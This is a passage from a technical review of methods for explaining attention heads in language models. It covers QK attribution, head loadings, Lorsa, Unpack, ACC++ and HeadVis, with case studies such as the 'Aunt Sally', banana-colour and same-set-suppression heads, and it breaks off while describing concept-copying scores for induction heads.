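If 50 features are active at each position, each side has 52 parts, counting the bias and the error. The score is then the sum of 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, and 2,500 of these are pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest. If a model normalises the residual vector before it enters a head, they first adjust the feature directions to account for the normalisation.

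The factor v_mᵀ W_QK v_n depends only on the model's weights and the feature directions. It is the attention counterpart of a virtual weight, and interference affects it as it does virtual weights. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a method that learns a mask to select which feature pairs to keep. In QK attribution, a pair contributes only if both features are active on the prompt. This removes most candidate pairs, but interference between active features remains.

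### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's score is useful only if the head did something relevant. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate a head loading, which is how much each head contributed to a given edge of the attribution graph.

This is difficult because information can pass between two features several layers apart through one head or several in sequence, and the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through any one head or skip attention at each layer. Across five layers, there are 17⁵ routes, or about 1.4 million, not counting the different positions a chain could pass through.

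Placing features at every layer solves this, because each edge then spans a single layer and no chain can form within it. Kamath and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and settled on sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer, because the alternatives accumulated too much error. But edges through MLP layers are then nonlinear, unlike those in graphs built from transcoders, so they may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the specific prompt.

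An edge between features in neighbouring layers has three parts, which run through attention, through the MLP and straight along the residual stream. For a source feature s at position p_s and a target feature t at position p_t, the attention part is

sum over heads h of a_s × a_t × (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Each term of this sum is one head's loading. Here V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, so the factor in brackets measures how much of the target feature's direction the head produces when it copies the source feature. The last factor is the attention weight after softmax. A head therefore has a high loading only if it attends from the target's position to the source's and its copy of the source feature contributes to the target feature's direction. The researcher then applies QK attribution to the attention scores of the heads with high loadings.

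Even a single-layer edge can depend on many heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared the small model GPT-2 with a version given further training to make its attention sparse. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", the ordinary model used more than 40 heads and the sparse one used five. On average, accounting for 90% of an edge took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the sparse model. The sparse model is therefore easier to explain, but explanations of it may not apply to the ordinary one.

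### Two reasons to attend to "Sue"

Kamath and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku this prompt: "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad ...". The model continues with "Sue", and the relevant heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Part of the heads' attention score comes from a word match, in which "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side. Such a match is the usual sign of an induction head that copies, as a later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread explains when comparing this kind of head with one that matches rhymes. Another part of the score comes from matching "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the two sides.

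The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two matches add up.

| Contribution to the score (invented) | "Token after 'Mary'" at "Sue" | "Name of aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" at the second "Mary" | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" at the second "Mary" | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The four entries add up to 5.3. Suppose all other terms add 0.7, so that "Sue" scores 6.0, while one rival token scores 4.0 and the rest score too low to matter. Softmax then gives "Sue" a weight of 0.88. Removing "token after 'Mary'" from the key side deletes the left column and lowers the weight to 0.23. Removing "name of aunt or uncle" from the key side deletes the right column and lowers the weight to 0.48. Removing both features lowers it to 0.04.

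The small entries show that the two matches are independent. If the head compared just one property of the two tokens, every entry in the table would be a row value times a column value, and the two diagonals would have equal products. Here the products are 6.0 and 0.02. Kamath and colleagues likewise saw no strong contributions in the real heads from mixed pairs such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle". The heads therefore make at least two separate comparisons, so it is wrong to describe them as matching only the word or only the concept. The full list of terms also includes others. For example, the query-side bias matches general name features on the key side, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the current token is.

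A feature's concept label also needs checking. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the model links the name to the title through heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt". The attention scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. A feature that is active on any name directly after "Aunt" or "Uncle" would therefore behave like one for the family relationship. Replacing "Aunt" with "my mother's sister" would help distinguish them, because it keeps the relationship but removes the usual cue.

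### Testing the explanations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues selected the heads with high loadings between "Sally" and the second "Aunt", roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those features entered the heads' QK circuits. The heads could still copy the same information from any token they attended to, so the test isolated the features' effect on attention. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

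The second case was a French prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which asks for the opposite of "small" and which the model completes with "grand" ("large"). Earlier attribution graphs had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers had guessed that certain heads reverse meanings. Head loadings traced these edges to a limited set of heads, whose scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "large" much less likely, and the model began to predict French synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

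This explains when the heads attend, but the reversal itself depends on what they copy. *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines this through OV circuits and identifies heads that map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south" in models of various sizes and designs. The two results fit together well, although they come from different models.

The multiple-choice prompt asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the relevant heads attend to the tokens of that option. Their scores come largely from "correct answer" features on the key side. These features match the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the context requires a multiple-choice answer. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option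 B and, in some runs, also added them to option A or C. They report that the changes in the model's answer confirmed the mechanism. How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains largely unexplained. The graph suggests that features for 1945 combine with features for the end of the war, but error terms hide most of the inputs from other tokens.

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the banana's color and comparing it with the one in the question. The "Yes" answer depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" answer on a feature for discordant statements. Both features received their input from features at "banana", and differences in those inputs could not explain which of the two became active.

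The difference was in which heads carried the information, and in this case that determined the answer. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that attended from "yellow" to "banana" concordance heads, and those that attended from "red" to "banana" discordance heads. The pair of features for yellow and banana raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score, while the pair for red and banana did the opposite.

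The intervention supported this account. On the yellow prompt, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. But turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

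The banana example alone does not show that the heads check truth, because heads that respond to familiar word pairs would behave the same way. "Banana" and "yellow" often occur together in text, so swapping yellow for red makes the statement false and also makes the word pair less familiar. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would be a more informative test, since it is false but its words often occur together.

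The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", which is harder to explain by familiar word pairs. At "23", features for numbers separated by an interval of five are active on the query side. On the key side, the feature for "5" raises the concordance heads' score and lowers the discordance heads' score, and the feature for "6" does the reverse. The model seems to recognise that 18 and 23 belong to a sequence that goes up in fives, which is more than matching words but is not addition. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum. Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and say more work is needed to establish which properties these heads can detect.

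### What the score leaves unexplained

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. In the invented "Sue" example, removing the aunt-or-uncle feature lowered the weight from 0.88 to 0.48 because a rival token scored 4.0. If the rival had scored 0, the same removal would have lowered the weight only from 0.998 to 0.98. The list of feature pairs for "Sue" would be identical in both cases. A head may also attend to a token mainly because something suppresses the alternatives. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions at every position, but they have to find the important ones by hand.

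Many models use rotary position embeddings, which complicate the explanation by rotating the query and key vectors by angles that depend on token position. The matrix between the query and key sides then changes with position, so the same pair of features can contribute different amounts to the attention score at different distances. The score also reflects positional information that is absent from the residual stream and therefore from the features. This matters especially for induction. If a text contains several titles followed by names, each name should attend to the most recent title, and Kamath and colleagues leave open how the model does this.

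The terms containing errors are included in the sum but have no interpretation. If they are large, the readable pairs may account for only a small part of the score. The heads' names are also provisional, because the researchers name each head after its role on the prompt in question and expect it to have other roles in other text.

### Methods that start from something else

Other methods avoid some of these limits but have different requirements. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) requires the researcher to choose in advance which property to look for. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires training a substitute for the attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which has many simpler heads. Two other methods work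 directly on the original model and need no training: Unpack, from *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), and ACC++, from *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What it needs | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Sparse autoencoders for the layers studied | Pairs of labelled features that make up a score on one prompt |
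| Contrastive covariances | A chosen property, and many examples that match or differ in it | The part of a head's queries and keys that carries the property |
| Lorsa | A trained substitute for each attention layer | Thousands of heads, each of which writes in one direction |
| Unpack | One run of the model | Paths between components, labelled by query, key or value |
| ACC++ | One run of the model and a cut-off for the attention weight | A small set of signals whose removal stops the head attending |

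### Isolating a category or a position in a list

Lee and colleagues compare two types of key for the same query vector q. One key, k⁺, matches the query in the chosen property, and the other, k⁻, does not. Ideally, the two keys are the same in every other way. Averaging over many examples gives

C⁺ = E[q (k⁺)ᵀ], C⁻ = E[q (k⁻)ᵀ], ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each matrix has an entry for every combination of a query dimension and a key dimension. Anything that contributes equally to both averages cancels in the subtraction, so what remains comes from the match. A singular value decomposition then splits ΔC into paired query and key directions, ordered by strength. Lee and colleagues count how many pairs are needed to capture 99% of the squared size of ΔC, and take this as the number of dimensions the head uses for the property.

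The method was first tested on single heads trained on an artificial task with two known properties. It recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had room for both. Heads that were too small stored the properties in superposition, and the estimates became unreliable.

They then studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pick out items of a requested category from a list. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each category needed only one direction. They took two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, and swapped the parts that lay in these five directions. Attention moved from the requested item towards the other one, much more than when they swapped the parts in five random directions. Some attention stayed on the requested item, so the heads must also use other properties.

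A second experiment used prompts of the form "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z … Which box is the jam in?". A head can find the right box by the object's identity or by its place in the list. To isolate place, Lee and colleagues shuffled the objects between prompts and compared the box in the same place as the queried object with boxes in other places. To isolate identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object, for example jam with pen, so that the box kept its place but held a different object.

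Place usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, swapping both moved most of it, and swapping random directions had almost no effect. Part of such a head's score comes from counting places in the list, though someone who saw only the attention pattern might conclude that the head tracks what each box contains. The method can also divide each score into parts from place and identity and an unexplained remainder, but if the two sets of directions overlap, the result depends on which part the researcher removes first.

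How far we can trust the labels depends on the comparison. In the artificial task, the two keys differed only in the property under study. The category experiment compared words in the requested category with words outside it, and these differ in more than category. Fruits and vehicles, for example, usually appear near different words. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the property a researcher defines may not be the unit the model uses.

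### Replacing attention with thousands of simpler heads

Individual heads may be the wrong unit for explaining attention. Jermyn and colleagues trained some transcoders that restricted each feature to a single head. These usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the accuracy of unrestricted transcoders. Their features also looked worse and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. This suggests that models spread some attention tasks over several heads, as they spread features over neurons.

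Lorsa, a method by He and colleagues, is an attempt to separate these tasks. It replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000, only 128 of which are active at any token. Each new head can write in only one direction, and together they are trained to reproduce the original layer's output. In the version for the small model Pythia-160M, one head predicts "you" after a word that preceded "you" earlier in the text. If "thank you" has already appeared, the head attends from a later "thank" to that "you". Its query uses features for the current word, and its key uses features for the previous word and for "you". This is clearly a word-matching head, and it corresponds almost equally to two heads in the original model. He and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of Lorsa heads are similarly spread over several original heads.

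Other heads respond to numerical properties. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in the Llama substitute carry information about the first number. One detects numbers from 27 to 43, one detects numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one detects numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. In the 2026 version of the paper, He and colleagues also describe induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

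Lorsa simplifies a head's copying more than its matching of queries to keys. Accuracy fell when He and colleagues gave the heads fewer query and key dimensions, so groups of heads share full-sized query and key matrices. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends where it does therefore still requires breaking down its attention score. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that does this for Qwen3-1.7B, using a model in which Lorsa replaces the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLPs. For each Lorsa head in a graph, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lists the query and key features that contribute most to its score, individually and in pairs.

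Like other graphs built from substitute components, the resulting graphs may misrepresent how the original model works. The training objective compares only the outputs of the two attention layers, so a Lorsa head could produce the right output by attending to different tokens from the original heads.

### Tracing the original model

Unpack and ACC++ avoid this problem by splitting the score according to which earlier heads and MLPs wrote to the residual stream. Both test their methods on indirect object identification, a well-known task in which the model should, for example, complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice".

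In its basic form, Unpack holds the query fixed and calculates how much each earlier component contributed to the attention score through the key. It then repeats the calculation for those components until it reaches the input tokens. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so Unpack ranks components by how much their contributions vary between tokens. Other versions also follow the query and the value. On GPT-2, the method gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of 100 prompts. It also detected that the model suppresses a repeated name. When "Bob" appeared twice, the first kept its credit and the second lost it. This did not happen in prompts with three different names. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paths show which components matter and how they connect, but not what information they pass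 on.

For a more specific answer, ACC++ applies a singular value decomposition to a head's W_QK matrix, which yields paired query and key directions. A candidate signal is whatever one earlier component wrote along one of these directions. Franco and colleagues rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and remove them one at a time, recalculating softmax over all tokens after each removal, until the weight falls below a chosen threshold. This accounts for competition between tokens, which a breakdown of the score alone cannot do. They also apply the rotary transformation to the token vectors before the analysis, so one matrix per head works for all positions.

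Tracing back repeatedly from the answer produces a graph for a single prompt. On the Alice-and-Bob task in GPT-2, the graphs averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues then asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. A description counted as interpretable if it fitted those texts more often than random ones. In GPT-2, 63% passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. This test is lenient, since a description can pass without being accurate or complete. ACC++ also doesn't explain why an MLP wrote a particular signal.

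Because ACC++ produces a separate graph for each prompt, Franco and colleagues could check whether the model always solves the same task in the same way. In GPT-2, the graphs fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer, "Kelly", comes second in the pair. One important head attends to "Kelly" because of a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer comes first, the same head receives different signals, which reflect more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the graphs grouped mainly by wording. In both models, a head may therefore attend to the right name for different reasons in different sentences, even though the task and the answer's role are the same.

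## Checking what a head does across ordinary text

Researchers usually name a head after its role in one task, but the prompts for that task cover very little of the text a model handles. A head that helps choose "Alice" in a sentence about a drink is also active in recipes, computer code and court rulings, where there may be no name to choose. Its label may describe only one of several uses, or a side effect of something more general that the head does. Researchers have to examine the head on ordinary text to find out.

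### Why a role from one task can fail

In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7) lowers the score of the right name on the Alice-and-Bob task. Earlier researchers called it a negative head, which didn't explain why training would keep a component that works against the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the head on a replica of GPT-2's training text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it helps the model choose "war". On the name task, the repeated word is the right answer, so the same mechanism makes the model's prediction worse. When the researchers deleted everything else the head does, this mechanism accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's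 predictions.

L10H7 has one main role, which the narrow task misrepresented, but other heads have several. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The ten were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. This estimate is rough because it depends on human judgement of a small sample of features. But the researchers also checked L10H2 without features. It copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. In both tasks, removing it raised the loss more than removing any other head in its layer. *Successor Heads* (2023) had already described a head that mainly predicts the next item in a sequence but also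 predicts acronyms.

The usual methods for finding a task's circuit do not reveal such mixtures. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits for two tasks, addition and recalling which object is in which box. They scored each circuit by how much of the full model's preference for the right answer it preserved, with 1 for all of it and 0 for none. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. But when they searched on an equal mix of examples from both tasks, they got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A high score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism.

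The same problem can arise within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit transferred, and in 7 neither did. Different circuits can still share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits for copying across inputs from different frequency bands and found a largely shared core. In Pythia-1b, that core included every head classed as an induction head.

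A head can also matter to a task because it matters to nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits of heads and MLP layers for six tasks in five models. With one of their two search methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and three of them were heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two to whatever was relevant to each task. Someone who had studied only addition might have concluded that these heads were specific to addition.

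### From a metric to a test sentence

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, an interactive tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text, to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They began by ranking all heads on a simple metric, because heads with extreme values often do something recognisable. One such metric is the induction score, which is the average attention from the second A to B in text of the form "A B … A".

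The next step is to read the text on which a head is most active and look for a pattern in how its tokens attend to one another. Anthropic's public code, *headvis*, also samples examples from each tenth of the head's activity range, so a researcher can check whether the pattern holds when the head is less active. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced ready-made pages of such examples for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

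If the examples suggest several behaviours, the researcher can check whether they also differ inside the head. HeadVis collects the head's query, key and output vectors at the token pairs where the head's output is largest. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. Separate clusters along these directions suggest separate behaviours. QK attribution can show which pairs of features produced a particular attention score. Finally, the researcher writes new sentences for which the proposed role clearly predicts the head's behaviour.

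| Step | What it offers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank heads by a metric | A short list of candidates | The induction score counts only exact repeats, so it underrates heads that match rhymes, for example |
| Browse examples | A first guess at the role | The visible token may not be what matters |
| Cluster the activations | Signs of separate behaviours | Clusters may not affect the attention score, or may separate only in directions that PCA leaves out |
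| Run QK attribution | The features behind one score | Explanations of single examples do not add up to a general rule |
| Write custom sentences | A test of a prediction | The sentences may isolate a small part of what the head does |

### The line-width head and the year 1986

One of the heads came from earlier research on how the model tracks line length. This early-layer head attends from one newline to the previous one, which helps the model count the characters in the line. Luger and colleagues found that on ordinary text it also attends between the two tokens of a year from 1000 to 1999. The model's tokenizer splits these years into pieces such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. They also found that it attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

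The three behaviours formed distinct clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. The researchers had assigned each token pair to a behaviour using simple rules about the tokens, without using the PCA, so the clusters were independent evidence that the head handles the three cases differently. Few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three behaviours. A more direct test would be to split the head into three simpler heads that together reproduce its output, but the researchers leave this to future work.

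The researchers then looked more closely at the years. On individual examples, QK attribution paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits after it, which fits a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they put each year in turn into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attributions explained the scores on the individual examples, but neither they nor the attention patterns had shown this limit. The researchers had to test the remaining years to find it.

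A head can have several roles without superposition because it can write along many directions. If it uses different directions for newlines and years, later layers can distinguish the two from its output alone. An MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell which one applies. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head uses different directions for its roles.

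### The answer-selection head and its loose description

Kamath and colleagues had found that the second head attends to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Its most active examples on ordinary text included a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. The tokens gave only a vague idea of what the head does, and the PCA showed one continuous cloud.

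Feature-level analysis showed that in each example the head copied content from the token it attended to. The key-side features represented content that was relevant in that context, and the query-side features represented being about to produce such content. However, each example involved different features. For instance, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have one general behaviour, or many separate ones that follow the same template.

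To investigate, Luger and colleagues compared features after multiplying their directions by the head's key matrix. The quantity of interest is

cos(W_K v_a, W_K v_b)

where v_a is the "correct answer" feature and v_b is any other feature. In an invented two-dimensional example, let the features be (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the key matrix keeps only the first number, both become 1, and the head computes the same key from either. The real head does something similar. Several features that are nearly orthogonal to "correct answer" in the residual stream end up close to it after the key projection, and they too mark the relevant content in some context. The same holds on the query side. For the years behaviour of the line-width head, by contrast, the features with the strongest connections to a years feature were all about years.

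This supports the idea of a single general role, which is the researchers' best guess, though they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and "copies the relevant content" is loose enough to fit almost any useful copying. Some matches could also be due to chance, because the projection maps 10 million features into the much smaller space of one head's keys. The researchers do not yet have a description precise enough for them, or another model acting as a grader, to check every example and count the exceptions.

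### A head that attends to the odd one out

The third head is mostly active on places, people and sports teams. In one example, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. This did not fit well with the idea that the head links teams to their players, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item did not belong. The head attended from "Madrid" more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe.

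A systematic test used 185 generated sentences, each of which named five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, although one was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98% of the sentences, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

To see how this happens, the researchers used the head's weights to compute a query for each country and a key for each city from short, separate prompts. They then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's projections, countries and their own cities had a mean similarity of +0.17. The head therefore turns a positive similarity into a negative one, which lowers attention to the country's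 own cities. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

The evidence for the mechanism is good, but the tests don't quite support the label. Countries appear in text alongside their own cities more often than alongside foreign ones, so a head that suppressed familiar pairs of names would give much the same results. The label also doesn't fit all of the head's examples from ordinary text. Some do not involve places, and in others all the places come from the same region. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

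### From "Ivory" to "a"

One ordinary text was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. The head attended from "Ivory" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which made no sense until QK attribution showed that the strongest feature pair was a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia.

If the mismatch between the two countries caused the attention, removing the mismatch should reduce it. The researchers replaced only the country's name in the text.

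| Name in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The Zambia swap alone would be weak evidence, because any change to the text might have disturbed the attention. Swapping in the 51 other countries provides a control, because those swaps also change the name but keep the mismatch. Attention to "a" mostly stayed well above the level for Zambia, as same-set suppression predicts. But the median of 0.27 is much closer to Zambia's 0.08 than to the original score of 0.87, so the mismatch explains only part of that score. Something more specific to "Ivory" must account for the rest. It may matter that "Ivory" is only the first word of the country's name.

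Luger and colleagues still had to explain why a Zambian feature was active at "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to that name and found an earlier head that attends there and writes the same Zambian features that the later head's key uses. Interpretability researchers call it K-composition when one head's output shapes a later head's keys. Removing the earlier head's output and measuring attention to "a" again would test this step directly.

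A list of attended tokens could not have explained this link, because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia and the information had moved to that position from another one. The example also reverses the pattern in the city sentences, where a country attended to the city that did not fit. In this case the country is the word that does not fit, and it attends to a position carrying information that does. The researchers regard both as cases of a broader behaviour that they have not yet described.

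### A head that depends only on the words

For some heads, the tokens alone are enough to tell what the head does. GPT-2 small's L1H5 attends from a word to others in the same category, such as from "red" to "blue" and "green", or from "Monday" to "Friday". But it does not attend from "red" to another "red" or to "Red". If no other word in the category has appeared, it attends to the marker at the start of the text.

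Replacing the outputs of earlier components with their averages showed that this behaviour depends on the token embeddings (the vectors with which the model first represents each token) and the first MLP layer, and hardly at all on position information or the first attention layer. The input that matters to L1H5 is therefore computed from each token separately, so a table of token pairs can describe its attention scores. Each entry is the usual score from W_QK, with each token represented by a vector x, the sum of its embedding and the first MLP's output. Scores are high between different words in the same category and low between a word and itself.

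The low scores on repeats are odd, because a head that matches similar vectors would normally give identical ones the highest score. The explanation lies in the symmetric part of W_QK, which reproduces the whole pattern on its own. It splits into directions p_i with strengths λ_i, called eigenvalues, and the score of a token with itself is

score(x, x) = sum over i of λ_i (p_i · x)²

Every square is positive or zero, so only negative eigenvalues can lower a word's score with itself. Of the 64 eigenvalues calculated for this head, 33 are negative. In an invented example, one direction represents the category "colour" and has λ = 1, while another separates individual colours and has λ = −1. If "red" is (2, 1), "blue" is (2, −1) and "dog" is (0, 1), then "red" scores 4 + 1 = 5 with "blue", 4 − 1 = 3 with itself, and −1 with "dog". Setting the negative eigenvalue to zero gives "red" a score of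 4 with both "blue" and itself. In the real table, weakening the negative eigenvalues likewise raised words' scores with themselves and kept the categories intact.

L1H5 and the same-set suppression head both respond to membership of a group, but claims about them need different evidence. For L1H5, a researcher can list the token pairs and predict the scores. Its groups reflect only the meaning that the model stores with each separate word, so "orange" and "red" get the same score whether the text is about paint or fruit. Listing token pairs for the suppression head would have missed the link from "Ivory" to "a".

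*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) applies a similar distinction to many heads. For some heads, the average attention over a body of text looks the same as if they used only token types and which tokens occur together. Induction heads differ because they attend to a token based on the pattern in which it appeared earlier. This comparison could show which heads need feature-level analysis, though an average can hide rare cases where context matters.

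### When one head is the wrong unit

These checks each start from a single head, but a behaviour can be spread across several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. It splits the model's weight matrices into simple parts, which are chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Head L1H1 looks like a standard "previous token head", but it places only about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to the previous token.

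Much of this attention comes from one query part and one key part that are spread across the heads and match most strongly at short distances. Removing this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query parts made no noticeable difference. The query part also matches a second key part, which is active on punctuation and line breaks, and this match is stronger at longer distances. L1H1 therefore has at least two behaviours, and it shares these two with other heads.

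Luger and colleagues wanted to see a harder case, in which a behaviour makes sense only when several heads are viewed together, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The previous-token behaviour does not qualify, because it can be seen by looking at L1H1 alone.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies the question in small transformers for which the correct computation is known. Their training sequences depend on several independent hidden factors, and predicting them well requires a separate update for each factor. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had found that transformers store such factors in orthogonal parts of the residual stream. Only some of the heads were divided in the same way, with each working on one factor. In other cases, several heads shared one factor, or one head contributed to several.

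This is because the heads' outputs are added together, so the correct update fixes only their total. Suppose the update for one factor requires a contribution of 0.6 from the previous token. One head can supply all of it, two can supply 0.3 each, or one can supply 0.8 and another −0.2. The prediction is the same each time, but the attention patterns differ. The paper's measure, effective subspace attention, therefore combines each head's attention with what its OV circuit writes to a given factor's part of the stream. This measure recovered the predicted computation even when the individual attention patterns were unreadable. In a real language model, nobody knows the right factors in advance, so an unreadable head may have several roles, share one role with other heads, or be the wrong unit to study.

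## Telling heads that match words from heads that match meanings

Induction heads, which continue "A B … A" with B, are the standard example of heads that work with words alone. An earlier head stores at each position which token came before, and the induction head uses this to find B. This works on random strings as well as on sentences, so it doesn't depend on meaning. But a model that translates a list of words, or gives their opposites, has to produce tokens that aren't in the text. Several groups have looked for heads that help with this by passing on meanings, and have had to rule out that these heads just match or copy words in a less obvious way.

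### Copying a token or a whole word

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces that mean little on their own, such as "card" and "inals" for "cardinals". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) used these splits to separate two types of copying. A head that copies one token at a time should carry only "card", but a head that copies the whole word as a unit should also carry information about "inals".

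Their prompts have two halves. The first half consists of random tokens followed by a multi-token word, such as "cardinals". The second half repeats the random tokens and adds the first piece of the word, "card". In a corrupted version of the prompt, other random tokens replace the whole first half, so the model has nothing to copy from. The researchers ran the model on the intact prompt and saved one head's output at the last random token, just before "card". They then inserted this output at the same place in the corrupted prompt and measured how much more likely "inals" became after "card". The average over 1,024 names and other terms is the head's concept-copying score:

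concept(h) = E[P(c₂ with the output of h inserted) − P(c₂)]

Here c₂ is the second token of the word, and both probabilities come from the corrupted prompt. For the token-copying score, random tokens r₁, r₂ and so on take the place of the word, and the researchers look at the very next token:

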